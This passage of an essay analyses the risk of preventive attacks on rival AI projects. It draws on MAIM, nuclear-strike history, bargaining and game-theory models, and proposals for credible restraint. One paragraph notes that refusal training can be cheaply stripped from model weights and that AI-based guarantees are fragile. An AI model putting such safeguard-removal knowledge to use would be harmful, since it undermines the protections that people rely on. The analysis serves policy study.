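If a strike would delay the rival by only two years, hardening the project makes covert sabotage no longer worthwhile. A missile strike never was, so the threatening state has to give in and MAIM fails. If a strike would delay the rival by six years, the state prefers covert sabotage while the project is unhardened and a missile strike once it is hardened. Hardening then raises the chance of escalation from 2% to 15%. A builder that underestimated how long its datacentres would take to replace could therefore provoke a missile strike by hardening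 them.

States with weak AI programmes might have even fewer choices. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that Russia, for example, might prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy that accepts this danger. The United States could harden its AI projects, conceal its progress and promise massive retaliation for any sabotage. They call this risky, but they are not convinced it is riskier than a MAIM standoff without agreed red lines, and it would preserve the chance of an American victory. An agreement to leave projects exposed would require states to resist the temptation to adopt this strategy, and the leading state would be the most tempted.

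Mueller, one of the RAND critics, has since proposed making AI more resilient, while Mazarr favours mutual restraint. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) draws on the Cold War, when the superpowers' rivalry became more stable. A resilient AI industry would give an attacker less to gain by striking first, just as missile submarines reduced the gain from a nuclear first strike. But it would also take away a rival's means of stopping a recursion. MAIM instead calls for AI projects to remain vulnerable and for the means of attacking them to be well protected.

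The transition from one arrangement to the other could be the most dangerous period. A rival that saw a fortified datacentre under construction would know that its chances of stopping the project were about to fall. It would then have the usual motive for preventive war, and it would have only until the datacentre was finished to act.

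## How likely is a preventive attack over AI?

No government has openly attacked a rival's AI project to stop it, so the best evidence comes from attacks on nuclear programmes, which also aim to stop research that could later shift the balance of power. In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, written before the recent strikes on Iran, the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 on which someone targeted nuclear facilities or materials in a country without nuclear weapons.

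Most attacks on nuclear facilities came during wars that had started for other reasons. British commandos tried to destroy a heavy-water plant in German-occupied Norway in 1942, and Allied bombing the next year set back its output by a few months. Iraq repeatedly bombed Iran's unfinished power station at Bushehr in the 1980s. Outside wars, states have bombed nuclear facilities only a few times. Israel did so twice without warning, hitting Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 and a Syrian reactor in 2007. This fits Bas and Coe's finding that attacks are rare even when a programme seems close to success.

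Fuhrmann, who has studied these attacks statistically with Sarah Kreps, says that how threatening a programme looks depends mainly on whether the two states have a history of violent conflict and whether the state that wants the bomb is authoritarian. Every strike on a state without nuclear weapons hit a non-democracy, although several democracies considered building the bomb or built it. Israel bombed Iraq, which had fought it in 1948 and 1973. Israel left Algeria alone, even though Algeria may also have wanted nuclear weapons, because the two countries had never fought a major war.

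Two governments can judge the same reactor differently. In 2007 Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked President George W. Bush to bomb a reactor in Syria. Bush thought the mission would be easy, but he refused because bombing a sovereign country without warning or an announced justification would cause "severe blowback". Israel then bombed it alone. Israel had much more to fear from a Syrian nuclear weapon than America did. Military difficulty can't explain why only Israel attacked, because America had the stronger air force.

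None of these targets could retaliate with nuclear weapons, whereas the United States and China both can. Fuhrmann mentions only one attack on the nuclear facilities of a nuclear-armed state, in 1991, when Iraq fired Scud missiles at Dimona, Israel's main nuclear site, and missed by a wide margin.

Great powers have considered attacking one another's nuclear programmes at least three times. Some American officials wanted to strike the Soviet Union after 1945, President Kennedy seriously considered attacking China's programme in the early 1960s, and the Soviet Union considered attacking it in 1969. None of these attacks happened, which is encouraging, but three cases are too few to show that such attacks are very unlikely. If governments that seriously considered an attack went ahead 30% of the time, there would still be a 34% chance of no attack in three cases.

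The record also leaves out governments that never started a programme because they feared an attack, like the deterred builder in Debs and Monteiro's model. A small number of attacks could therefore mean that threats work, or that states seldom want to attack.

### Attacks rejected and attacks carried out

The bargaining models predict an attack when a state expects a large shift in power and a war whose losses it can bear. Four well-known decisions broadly fit this prediction.

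| Decision | Expected cost of attacking | Expected change if the state waited | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States and the Soviet Union, after 1945 | A long war, with Soviet armies overrunning much of Europe | The Soviet Union would be able to destroy American cities | No attack |
| Soviet Union and China, 1969 | War with the world's most populous country, and some risk of nuclear retaliation | China's small arsenal would grow | No attack |
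| Israel and Iraq, 1981 | Few losses | Iraq might build a bomb | Attack |
| Israel, the United States and Iran, 2025 | Missile attacks and disrupted shipping, but no nuclear retaliation | Iran might build a bomb | Attack |

The United States had the strongest motive of the four, because it held a nuclear monopoly until 1949 and expected to lose it. But NSC-68, a policy paper written for President Truman in April 1950, rejected a surprise attack. Its drafters doubted that bombing would make the Soviet government surrender, and they expected Soviet forces to overrun much of Europe and Asia in response. They also thought many Americans would find such an attack repugnant, a consideration the models leave out.

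In 1969, after deadly clashes on the Chinese border, Soviet officials asked American diplomats how Washington would react to a strike on China's nuclear facilities. China had tested its first bomb five years earlier, so the largest part of the shift in power had already happened. An attack could only have kept China's arsenal small, and might have led to years of fighting along a very long border. In Powell's condition, Δ had shrunk while d remained high.

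Israel expected its 1981 raid on Iraq's nuclear reactor to do Israel very little harm. Iraq was already at war with Iran, and its nuclear programme depended on that one reactor. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, said that Saddam Hussein would otherwise have built several bombs and that Israel would have been lost. If Begin believed this, even delaying the programme by a few years was worth a great deal to him.

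Fuhrmann pointed out that an attacker would probably have to destroy at least six sites in Iran, which made success much less likely than in Iraq or Syria, and that Iran could respond by closing the Strait of Hormuz. Israel attacked anyway on 13 June 2025, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites nine days later. Israel had already badly damaged Iran's air defences and Iran's ally Hezbollah, so it had less to fear from retaliation than when Fuhrmann was writing.

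The attackers did not need to agree on what Iran was doing. In March 2025 the US director of national intelligence told Congress that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. In June Israel's government said the danger was imminent, and President Trump dismissed the director's assessment.

The strikes did not end the conflict either. In March 2026, while fighting the United States, Iran bombed Amazon datacentres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. So a government has already treated a rival's commercial datacentres as military targets. But Iran was retaliating in a war, and the attack is not evidence that it wanted to halt American AI research.

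These cases fit the models partly because the models are flexible: anyone who knows what a government decided can find drawbacks and fears that would explain it. But the expected shift in power was serious in all four cases, and the two attacks happened where the attacker had least to fear from retaliation. A missile strike by China or the United States on the other's datacentres would be much more like 1969 than 1981 in its risk of retaliation. A covert cyberattack would have smaller drawbacks for the attacker than an attack in any of the four cases, and the nuclear record gives little evidence of how often states would use one.

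### What would have to be true for an attack over AI

Burdette and Demelash (2025), two researchers at RAND, apply the theory of preventive war directly to artificial general intelligence (AGI) in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They work through three scenarios and conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They assume rapid technical progress and examine its political effects, so their conclusion does not depend on AI falling short of its developers' expectations.

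Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, an AI newsletter, quotes the four variables that they think would determine the risk:

- the kind of power shift that a state expects;
- how well different forms of attack would work;
- what those attacks would cost;
- how inevitable conflict with the rival seems, whether as a war or as extreme demands once the rival is stronger.

Powell's model contains the first and third of these. He assumes that an attack either wins or loses the whole dispute, and that a stronger rival will demand everything it can get. Burdette and Demelash treat both assumptions as open questions, which gives a state more reasons not to attack.

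A rough formula combines the four. Let s be the chance that an attack stops the project, q the chance that the project would otherwise bring dominance, and h the chance that the rival would use its dominance against the state. G is what the state would then lose, and C is the expected cost of attacking, including the risk of escalation. An attack pays if

s × q × h > C/G.

The formula and the figures below are new illustrations.

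| What the government believes | s | q | h | It attacks if the cost is below this share of what it could lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is an ordinary technology | 60% | 10% | 50% | 3% |
| AI might be decisive | 60% | 50% | 70% | 21% |
| AI will be decisive, and the rival is an enemy | 80% | 90% | 90% | 65% |

The three probabilities are multiplied together, so if any one is low, most of the motive for attacking disappears. Burdette and Demelash similarly write that leaders might take the gamble if they expected a decisive and irreversible shift in power, thought their enemies were committed to destroying them, and believed that force could prevent this without starting a general war. Few governments are likely to believe all of that about a nuclear-armed rival, but one that did would accept losses about 20 times as large as a sceptical government would.

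Clark takes the paper to mean that AI would be safest for international stability if it spread slowly, like a fairly normal technology, and that recursive self-improvement would be the main exception.

### Protecting a monopoly or preventing one

Burdette and Demelash find that states are relatively more likely to attack to preserve their own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. This is surprising at first sight, because the state facing a rival's monopoly has more to lose. It might end up at the rival's mercy, while a monopolist whose rival catches up returns to a balance of power.

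A calculation using the earlier models suggests how the finding could still be right. Suppose a monopolist has a 90% chance of winning a war today, but only a 50% chance once its rival has caught up. With δ = 0.95, an attack is rational under Powell's formula if war would destroy less than about 27% of the stakes. The limit is almost the same, about 29%, for a state that is evenly matched today and thinks its rival has a 50% chance of achieving dominance.

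The two states would probably face very different wars, though. A monopolist could use its AGI to plan the attack, find the rival's computers and defend itself, so it might expect to lose little. It would also have seen what AGI can do. The state without AGI would have to attack a stronger rival based on a forecast, which most governments would find hard to justify to themselves.

This ranking reverses if the state without AGI becomes certain that its rival will soon be dominant, because it would then accept a far more destructive war. The monopolist's advantage also shrinks if nuclear deterrence holds, as Fearon expects, because attacking would then put the monopolist's cities at risk too.

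*Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, the revised version, keeps both conclusions but compares the two motives for "preventive attacks", where the first abstract compared them for "preventive war". It describes its variables as shaping pressure for preventive military action, but still calls the probability of *war* low. A single air raid that the victim chose not to answer would be an attack but not a war, so a low probability of war does not imply that attacks are equally unlikely.

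The distinction also helps explain why forecasts differ so much. The first two of Delaney's estimates, 70% and 60%, together imply a 42% chance that China would sabotage American AI effectively. But the actions he lists range from cyberattacks and hired criminals cutting cables, through assassinations of researchers and missile strikes, to nuclear explosions high above the United States to destroy its electronics. He expects actions to be much less likely the more violent they are, so someone could accept his 42% and still agree with Burdette and Demelash that war is unlikely.

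### Sabotage as the default in a simple game

Some models predict hostility without reference to history. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) begins with a Prisoner's Dilemma between the United States and China. Mutual cooperation brings the most economic growth, but each state does better by sabotaging its rival, whatever the rival does, so both sabotage each other.

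The payoffs below are invented to show how such a game works. "Compete" means racing while sabotaging the other side, and the first number in each cell is the American payoff.

| | China cooperates | China competes |
|---|---|---|
| United States cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| United States competes | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China cooperates, the United States gets 5 by competing and 3 by cooperating. If China competes, the United States gets 1 by competing and 0 by cooperating. China faces the same choice, so both compete and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both cooperated.

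In this game, sabotage does not deter either state, because each sabotages the other whether or not the other behaves well.

Root then adds repeated play, preemptive strikes and the "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might make possible, and finds that each strengthens the incentives to compete. The result for repeated play is unexpected because repetition usually helps states cooperate. In the example, suppose each state cooperates until the other cheats and then competes forever. A state that cheats gets 5 that year and 1 every year afterwards, while cooperation is worth 3 every year, so cooperation lasts if δ is at least 0.5.

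A possible breakthrough changes this. Suppose that cheating also gives a state a chance w of dominance worth 10 in every later year. Cooperation then requires

δ ≥ 2 / (4 − 9w).

If cheating brings a 10% chance of dominance, patience (δ) must be at least 0.65 to deter it. Above about 22%, no degree of patience is enough, because a side that cheats may never be punished. This calculation is illustrative and isn't Root's, but it shows how a decisive advantage can remove the usual benefit of a long relationship.

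Root finally includes the dangers that build up as the race continues, such as misuse, loss of control and the spread of dangerous AI, and finds that they could make cooperation possible. In the example, if each state that competes adds a risk of disaster that lowers both states' expected payoffs by R, competing against a cooperative rival is worth 5 − R. This is less than the 3 from cooperating when R is above 2. Against a competitive rival, competing is worth 1 − 2R and cooperating is worth −R, so cooperating is better when R is above 1. Each state should therefore cooperate whatever the other does when R is above 2.

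*A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state, and a high value of R could lead to the same conclusion. Game theory alone can't establish whether two states will sabotage each other or cooperate, because the result depends on the payoffs the modeller chooses, which reflect how dangerous the modeller thinks a race is. Root's results show which beliefs would make sabotage attractive, but they don't estimate how often states would attempt it.

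### How two nuclear powers might still come to blows

Rendall and colleagues draw on earlier research in international relations and have no model or data of their own. Their paper describes three dangers in a race to superintelligence: losing the race, causing a war and losing control of the AI. They begin with reasons to doubt that the race would cause a war. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and policymakers with no experience of it are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not eliminate a rival's programme. Striking datacentres would mean attacking a nuclear-armed state for something that looked harmless, and Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war over that.

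The nuclear record only partly supports this last argument. Israel bombed Osirak, a civilian reactor supplied by France and under international safeguards. Bushehr was also meant to produce electricity. A civilian purpose did not protect either reactor once a hostile government suspected another use. However, both belonged to states without nuclear weapons, so the better reason to expect restraint between the United States and China is that each could retaliate.

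Rendall and his co-authors do not rule out war. They point out that in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States risked a nuclear war over Soviet missiles that might have changed the balance of power. A government might take a similar risk to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, especially if it had clear evidence that the rival's leading AIs were already in an intelligence explosion. American leaders had photographs of the missiles in Cuba, but evidence of an intelligence explosion would probably be much less clear because AI research is hard to observe.

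They also point to Taiwan, which China claims and which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. An AI race would add to the existing tension and could make a crisis there more likely to end in war. Delaney adds that if China and the United States were already fighting over Taiwan, attacks on datacentres in the US would seem less outlandish.

A military attack on an AI project may be most likely during a war that began for other reasons. Most attacks on nuclear facilities happened during such wars, when the attacker had already accepted the risks of fighting, and so did Iran's attack on Amazon's datacentres. A government considering a strike in peacetime would have to weigh the danger of the whole war that might follow, while one already at war would weigh only the added danger of hitting another target. That added danger could still be large if the target were in a nuclear power's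 homeland. A forecast based only on the AI race would therefore leave out some of the risk.

### What American and Chinese leaders appear to believe

All of these forecasts depend on what governments think recursive self-improvement would bring. RAND's Jim Mitre told the Senate Armed Services Committee that AGI might suddenly produce a "decisive wonder weapon", such as a first cyberattack so effective that the victim could not launch one in return (Washington Times, 2025). His testimony does not show how many senators believed this.

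A RAND exercise gives a better idea of how such a belief could affect policy. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes sessions in which participants advised the American government on how to respond to the arrival of AGI. Their advice depended on how much time they thought the government had, which in turn depended on what they took AGI to be. Those who thought it gave an advantage to whoever moved first wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures and removed some of the checks that might catch a mistake. But participants in an exercise can recommend aggressive action without having to live with the results.

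The American government's behaviour is inconsistent. President Trump says the United States is ahead of China and will stay ahead, and his administration has announced that it wants global AI dominance. Yet it has repeatedly loosened export controls, for example by allowing Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that the government has not consistently committed to a race. A president who expected recursive self-improvement to produce one permanent winner would have little reason to let the main rival buy the hardware it needed. The administration may use "dominance" to mean something closer to market leadership than to a decisive strategic advantage.

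They doubt that China is racing either, partly because the secrecy and tight controls of the nuclear arms race are missing so far. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people and organisations linked to the United States have created and promoted almost all of the story that China is racing. Many of them work for technology companies, which may benefit from the competition. Some probably believe the story, and others may be exaggerating the threat.

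But public behaviour is weak evidence about a government that keeps its plans secret. China could look much the same from outside for some time whether it was investing heavily in AI for economic reasons or hiding a more ambitious project. It could also fear a self-improving American AI without wanting one of its own, and the likelihood of a preventive attack depends more on that fear than on China's own ambition.

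Delaney thinks influential people in China are more likely than those in the United States to doubt that today's language models can lead to superintelligence. If the doubters are wrong, China might not notice that an American AI is improving itself until it is too late to stop it. He also expects Chinese intelligence to follow American AI closely, but points out that it is easier for a spy to report what a laboratory is doing than for anyone to predict the result.

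He puts the chance that China would fear disempowerment at 70%, partly because he expects Chinese awareness to grow as AI becomes more capable. Even if China's leaders had this fear, they might prefer copying or stealing American advances to attacking, although a shortage of computing power might prevent China from competing even if it had the same models.

American leaders could misjudge China too. Delaney notes that China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little, so Washington might mistake a serious threat for a bluff. He thinks China would probably begin with small acts of sabotage, which would show where its limits were before anyone used missiles.

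### Why a false belief is enough

A government decides whether to attack based on its own estimates. The true chance that a rival's self-improving AI will bring dominance affects that decision only through what leaders believe, though it also affects what happens afterwards.

In the earlier model of uncertain dominance, a war that would destroy 30% of the stakes is rational if the chance of dominance is above 51%. Suppose the true chance is 10% but a government thinks it is 60%. The government calculates that attacking is worth 0.35 a year and waiting only 0.30, so it attacks, which would be rational if its estimate were right. At the true chance of 10%, waiting would have been worth 0.61, so by attacking the government gives up more than 40% of what it could have expected.

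A government that makes the opposite error, putting the chance at 10% when it is really 60%, will not attack and will probably regret waiting. Rendall and his co-authors see a similar trade-off in official scepticism about superintelligence. It makes preventive war less likely but may also lead governments to underestimate the danger that someone will lose control of an AI.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr warns that a state might fear subjugation merely because it thinks its rival is close to superintelligence, and that such fears have led to preventive wars before. A rival's AI could therefore provoke an attack even if it doesn't work, as long as it looks as though it might. Companies that need investors have good reason to make their AI look promising.

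A state that doesn't believe AI would give anyone a decisive advantage might still attack if it thought its rival did believe this and would soon sabotage the first state's datacentres to protect a lead. Similarly, Rendall and colleagues argue that a government might be quicker to use its nuclear weapons in a crisis if AI made it worry about a disarming strike, even if no such strike was possible.

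Clark reads the RAND work as suggesting that political leaders are more likely to attack if they are convinced of AI's enormous power. This creates a difficulty for anyone who briefs them, though Clark notes that keeping them ignorant seems an absurd alternative. Supporters of MAIM need leaders to be convinced, even though that belief could lead a government to attack by mistake, because a government that sees no danger in a rival's recursion will not threaten to stop it. Delaney accordingly lists raising China's awareness of the risks among the policies that a supporter of MAIM might favour.

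An attack might not correct the mistake either. After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, inspectors could search the country and establish that it had no nuclear weapons programme. But if a state ruined a rival's training run, nobody would find out what the finished AI could have done. Officials who had ordered the sabotage could go on thinking they had prevented a catastrophe, and would be more willing to order sabotage again.

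## Could a leading state promise restraint and be believed?

A state that feared its rival's self-improving AI would have much less reason to attack if the rival could credibly promise to leave it alone. Powell's model rules this out, because nothing would stop the rival from breaking the promise once it was stronger. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest look for ways around this problem. They ask how the United States could build the AI and keep its lead while convincing its adversaries that it would not threaten their survival, even if the AI made that easy. *AI and Grand Strategy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, applies "restraint" more broadly, to American grand strategy as a whole.

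The promise would serve America's interest if it made a preventive war less likely. The United States sometimes showed similar restraint during the Cold War, designing its nuclear forces to keep the standoff stable rather than to win a nuclear war. A promise about AI would also have to cover what private companies build. When Google's DeepMind produced AlphaGo, a program that played the board game Go better than any human, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

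### Tomorrow's gains and tomorrow's government

Patell and Guest identify two difficulties that a decisive advantage makes worse. In one, which they call the power-shift problem, a penalty that would restrain a government today may look small compared with what it could gain by dominating the world. A government whose economy had been multiplied by AI might hardly notice a trillion-dollar fine.

The second problem, the type-shift problem, is that intentions change. A president who sincerely promises restraint will eventually leave office, and a successor may not share that intention. The same president might also become more aggressive once dominance was within reach. No official has ever held so much power, so a record of moderation in ordinary politics is weak evidence of how anyone would use it.

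### How large a penalty would have to be

The paper's appendix adapts a 1997 model by Fearon. In the model, a leading state is about to gain a decisive advantage over a rival. The leader is either restrained, meaning it gains nothing by dominating the rival, or aggressive, and the rival does not know which. The leader can accept a penalty m that it incurs only if it breaks its promise of restraint. The rival then decides whether to attack, which would inflict a loss of c on each side.

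| Outcome | Restrained leader gets | Aggressive leader gets | Rival gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival attacks now | −c | −c | −c |
| The leader becomes dominant and keeps its promise | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The leader becomes dominant and breaks its promise | −m | V_D − m | −V_B |

V_D is what dominance is worth to an aggressive government. V_B is what the rival would lose, which Patell and Guest assume is more than c. Once an aggressive leader is dominant, it gets V_D − m by breaking its promise and nothing by keeping it. It therefore keeps the promise only if

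m ≥ V_D.

To deter an aggressive government, the penalty has to be at least as large as the value of dominance. If dominance is worth 100, the government will ignore a penalty of 90. If there is only a one-in-five chance that anyone could impose the penalty on a dominant state, it has to be at least 500.

A large enough penalty works by changing what an aggressive government would do later. It does not reveal which kind of government the rival is dealing with, because both kinds would accept it to avoid a war. Patell and Guest find one exception. An aggressive government may think that leaving its advantage unused is dangerous, perhaps because its rival would catch up. If it fears this more than a war now, and the penalty is at least V_D + c, it will refuse the penalty. Its refusal shows the rival that it is aggressive, but also leads to the war that the promise was meant to prevent.

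Spending money to prove good intentions works even less well. Suppose c is 30, V_D is 100 and the leader can avert an attack by spending money now. A restrained government would pay up to 30, the amount it saves by avoiding war. An aggressive one would pay up to 130, because it would also get to dominate its rival, so willingness to pay is not evidence of restraint. The money is also gone by the time the leader becomes dominant, so it has no effect on what the leader does next.

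### Four kinds of costly signal

A state's promise is more believable if the state loses something by making it or by breaking it. Patell and Guest use a list of four such signals from earlier research on how states show that they are willing to fight. The examples of troops and a foreign base come from that research.

| Signal | When the state pays | Example | Could it restrain a dominant state? |
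|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks its word | A public pledge to respect other countries' sovereignty | Only if the damage to its reputation outweighs dominance |
| Sunk cost | At once, whatever it does later | Mobilising troops | No |
| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | Maintaining a nuclear base in another country | No |
| Reducible cost | At once, but it recovers the money by keeping its word | Assets that a third party holds in escrow | Only if the assets are worth more than dominance |

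A public pledge relies on someone to punish the state for breaking it. American voters might not punish a president for deceiving a foreign adversary, especially if the country gained by it. As Delaney argued, penalties from other states would matter little to a dominant country. Patell and Guest think some deterrent would remain, because a government might rather be admired for its prosperity than rule as a tyrant, but they doubt this would be enough without other measures.

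Escrow gives a state a material reason to keep its word, but it usually needs an end date. If the United States got its assets back after ten years, it could then attack without losing them. Patell and Guest suggest using AI chips, which could stay abroad indefinitely because the United States could still run its AI on them remotely. The host country could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its promise.

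The size of the deposit is harder to settle, because assets worth 5% of today's American economy would be worth only 0.5% of one ten times larger. The deposit could grow with the economy, or consist of things that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as treasured historical artefacts. A dominant state might also take its deposit back by force. The host could destroy the assets at the first sign of an attack, so the aggressor would have to strike its victim and the host at the same moment.

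### Removing the ability to attack

A state can still break a promise backed by penalties if it is willing to accept them. Under what Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee, the state would instead give up the ability to dominate its rivals. For example, its AI might lack the skills needed to design decisive weapons, or might refuse to help anyone design them.

A leading state might make its promise of restraint believable with an "active shield", a weapon that can fire only after its own sensors detect an attack. The engineer Eric Drexler proposed the idea in the 1980s. Rivals would have to verify that the weapon worked this way and that the state had few ordinary weapons. The sensors would also have to resist deception, because the owner might fake an attack on itself to unlock the weapon, and an enemy might hide a real attack to keep it locked.

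A simpler weapon could check only its own location. Patell and Guest imagine a Minuteman III, an American nuclear missile, that disables itself on entering a rival's airspace. But that missile also could not retaliate against the rival. The lock that is simplest to verify would therefore weaken nuclear deterrence, which currently protects both sides more than any promise does.

States could also set up a mechanism that automatically punishes a first strike, for instance by cutting power to the attacker's military datacentres. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran worked somewhat like this. If a participant reported a serious violation, United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. An automatic power switch would be more dangerous to the state that accepted it, because an enemy able to fake evidence of a first strike could turn off that state's AI.

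Guarantees built into AI face deeper technical problems. Developers cannot yet make an AI reliably refuse requests, and anyone with access to a model's weights can cheaply remove its training to refuse. Rivals would also need to be sure that the leading state had no secret AI without the safeguards. Even a model that refused to design weapons might make scientific discoveries that people could turn into weapons.

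The AI that makes the promise may soon design its replacement, so the promise would last only if each generation refused to build a successor without the same guarantee. Patell and Guest warn that the ability to make an AI's behaviour permanent could itself be dangerous. Developers might be unable to correct a mistake, and a government could use the same method to lock in bad principles.

### What a government could do sooner

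Some of the paper's proposals need no new technology. AI companies could include respect for other countries' sovereignty in their model specifications, the documents that describe how their models should behave. The government could make such rules hard to change in secret. It could also appoint officials with a record of restraint and let more members of Congress see its most secret weapons programmes.

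Congress could also demand a say before any first strike. A 2014 bill would have required the president to consult Congress about a "significant armed conflict", which it defined as a combat operation involving members of the armed forces and lasting more than a week. That definition might not cover an attack by AI systems, which could involve no soldiers and end within hours. The president could also order a covert operation, and exceptions in current law might allow the White House to keep most of Congress uninformed indefinitely.

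Each of these measures is weak on its own, and Patell and Guest suggest using several together. Some could also backfire. If the Pentagon announced special rules for weapons invented by AI, a rival might conclude that the Pentagon was close to having such weapons.

### Why doubt makes reassurance easier

The demanding requirement that m be at least V_D applies when the rival is certain that the leader will become dominant and would abuse its power. Patell and Guest consider such certainty unrealistic. A rival may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is close to one, or that it would use one to destroy other countries.

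In their model, an attack costs the rival c for certain, and waiting costs it V_B if the leader abuses its power. The rival should therefore hold back as long as it thinks the chance of abuse is no higher than

c / V_B.

Suppose c is 30 and V_B is 100, so the limit is 30%. A rival that was sure of American dominance would hold back only if it saw at least a 70% chance that America would keep its word. Now suppose the rival sees a 70% chance that dominance is possible and, if it is, a 70% chance that the United States would achieve it, for a combined chance of 49%. It would then hold back unless it thought a dominant America was more than about 61% likely to abuse its power. In that case a modest improvement in trust could prevent a war, but it would achieve little with a rival that was certain of American dominance.

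As in the earlier models, much depends on how bad the rival thinks subjugation would be compared with war. If it thinks subjugation would be ten times worse, the limit falls to 10%.

Patell and Guest use the same limit for changes of government. Suppose each new presidential term brings a 10% chance that an aggressive government replaces a restrained one. The chance that this happens at least once is 27% over three terms and 34% over four, so with a limit of 30% the promise is believable for about 12 years. That may be long enough if the rival expects to catch up by then. The calculation assumes that an aggressive government would break the promise despite the penalty. If the penalty were large enough to deter even the most aggressive successor, changes of government would not make the promise less believable.

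### Protection, threats and reassurance together

A state that wants to avoid an attack on its AI has options besides making promises. Karl Mueller sorts them into three approaches in his chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. A state can protect its AI so that an attack would probably fail, threaten to retaliate, or make peace more attractive to its rival. Mueller emphasises that the last is part of deterrence. A government chooses between attacking and living with the alternative, and in 1941 Japan started a disastrous war because its leaders thought the alternative was desperate.

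Each approach changes a different part of the earlier condition for an attack, s × q × h > C/G. Protection lowers s, the chance that the attack succeeds. Threats raise C, the attack's expected cost. Reassurance lowers h, the chance that the rival expects the leader to use its dominance against it. Mueller also advises a leading state not to exaggerate AI's military potential, which would lower q, the chance that the rival expects dominance at all. With s = 60%, q = 50% and h = 70%, the left side is 21%. Halving either h or s reduces it to 10.5%.

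But these efforts can interfere with one another. A state that hardens its datacentres may look as though it is preparing to dominate. If hardening cut s from 60% to 50% but raised h from 70% to 90%, the left side would rise to 22.5% and an attack would become slightly more attractive. Sharing technology may reduce a rival's suspicions but improve its ability to attack. Mueller prefers measures that do little to threaten anyone, such as backup facilities and better methods of tracing cyberattacks.

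Reassurance is worth attempting because the other two approaches, protection and retaliation, have weaknesses. A state has to pay for protection in advance, and an attacker can look for whatever is left exposed. A state can't easily threaten retaliation when it may not know who attacked it. Threatening to damage the attacker's AI in return may also fail, because a state that is losing the race might gladly sacrifice its own weaker AI to destroy the leader's.

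Mueller gives three cautions about reassurance. The first is that reputations change slowly, and rivals believe actions more than words. The second is that leaving oneself vulnerable reassures a rival only if the rival thinks it could punish a betrayal severely enough. The third is that rewards work best when they continue for as long as the recipient behaves well, because a single reward gives it no reason to keep behaving well afterwards. With AI, however, the leader giving the rewards is the one whose future behaviour is in doubt, and it could stop them as soon as it no longer needed its rival's cooperation.

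### Restraint by the state that is behind

Michael Mazarr would also ask for a promise from the state tempted to attack. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes that the United States and China formally commit not to attack each other's AI projects, the reverse of MAIM. Each would also watch the other's progress closely, invest enough to avoid falling far behind, and prepare its society to withstand attacks and accidents involving AI. Mazarr calls this combination "Resilient Equilibrium".

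Mazarr admits that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to be enough. The proposal depends more on expecting superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and at different times in different fields. Some fields, such as biology and strategic decision-making, may be too unpredictable for even a very intelligent AI to master quickly. If this is right, neither country will face a single moment at which it must attack or submit.

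Krainin's model showed that gradual progress does not remove the motive for war if one country keeps gaining on the other. Mazarr answers that both countries should stay roughly even, but this gives each a reason to keep racing. If recursive self-improvement suddenly produced a large lead, the weaker state would be most likely to break the pledge, because keeping it would mean giving up its last chance to act. Mazarr accepts that a clear threshold could change both governments' calculations, but considers one unlikely.

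Frelinger and Mueller offer a plan that depends less on trust. Under their "AGI Rideout" strategy, America would make its AI industry more resilient and develop defences against rivals' AI-enabled forces. They present it as a way to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes and to leave future leaders as many options as possible, rather than as a way to win the race or slow it down.

Such defences could reduce the motive for preventive war even if the other side pulled ahead. In the extended bargaining model, a state that could still damage a more advanced attacker keeps some bargaining power, so waiting is less dangerous for it. It would have to trust its own defences rather than its rival's promises, but that trust would be hard to justify against weapons that nobody has yet invented.

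### Hedging as a test of intentions

A wary state can also make its rival's good behaviour more informative. Yoder (2019), in *Hedging for Better Bets*, models a declining state that does not know whether its interests conflict with those of a rising one. The rising state may cooperate because it is friendly, or because it is hostile and waiting to become stronger. Yoder finds that the declining state can more easily tell a friendly state from a hostile one if it hedges through limited containment short of war.

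For example, suppose a hostile rising state could gain 30 by acting aggressively now, or 60 by pretending to be friendly until it was stronger. It would pretend, so its cooperation would not show that it was friendly. Now suppose its rival strengthens its own alliances and restricts trade in military technology, which reduces the gain from waiting to 20. The hostile state would then do better to act aggressively now, even though this reveals its hostility. A friendly state has no such reason, so if the rising state still cooperates, it is probably friendly.

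In Yoder's model, these signals are informative enough to prevent war even when the shift in power is large. Preventive war is rational only when the declining state knows that its rival's goals are incompatible with its own. The drawback is some friction between states that could have been on friendly terms from the start.

This is more hopeful than Patell and Guest's finding that an aggressive state will always make the sacrifices needed to look restrained, because Yoder's declining state can reduce the reward for deception. A decisive advantage would make that much harder. If dominance were worth 1,000 to the hostile state in the example, containment would have to cut its chance of achieving dominance below 3% before that state preferred to take 30 now. The method also takes time, because the declining state has to watch how its rival responds to temptation. It would have many chances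 to do so if the AI's recursive self-improvement lasted several years, but might have almost none if it lasted a few months.

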